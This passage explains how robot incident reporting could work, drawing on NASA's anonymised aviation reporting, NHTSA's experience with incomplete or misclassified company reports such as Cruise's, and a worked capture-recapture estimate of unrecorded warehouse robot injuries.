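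An independent body that holds incident reports offers stronger protection to the people who file them. In US aviation, pilots and other staff can report near misses to NASA instead of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally doesn't punish people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar body for robots could collect reports from workers and from competing companies that would not share them with each other. It would also need exposure data, such as the hours robots spend working near people, to work out how common each danger is.

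Operators also have an interest in reporting as little as possible, as Cruise's incomplete reports showed. Even honest companies make mistakes, and NHTSA has found that companies sometimes listed driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse. The agency compares company reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, but it rejected a requirement for independent verification because this would delay urgent information. That is a good reason not to verify reports before companies file them, but it doesn't rule out auditing a sample afterwards.

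A second source of data also helps estimate how many injuries go unrecorded. Suppose a warehouse operator logs 40 robot injuries in a year, and the site's clinic independently records 30, of which 24 are also in the operator's log. The operator has logged 80% of the clinic's cases. If it logged the same share of all injuries, the true total is about 50, including four that neither source recorded. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, but severe injuries are more likely than bruises to appear on both, so the true total is probably higher.
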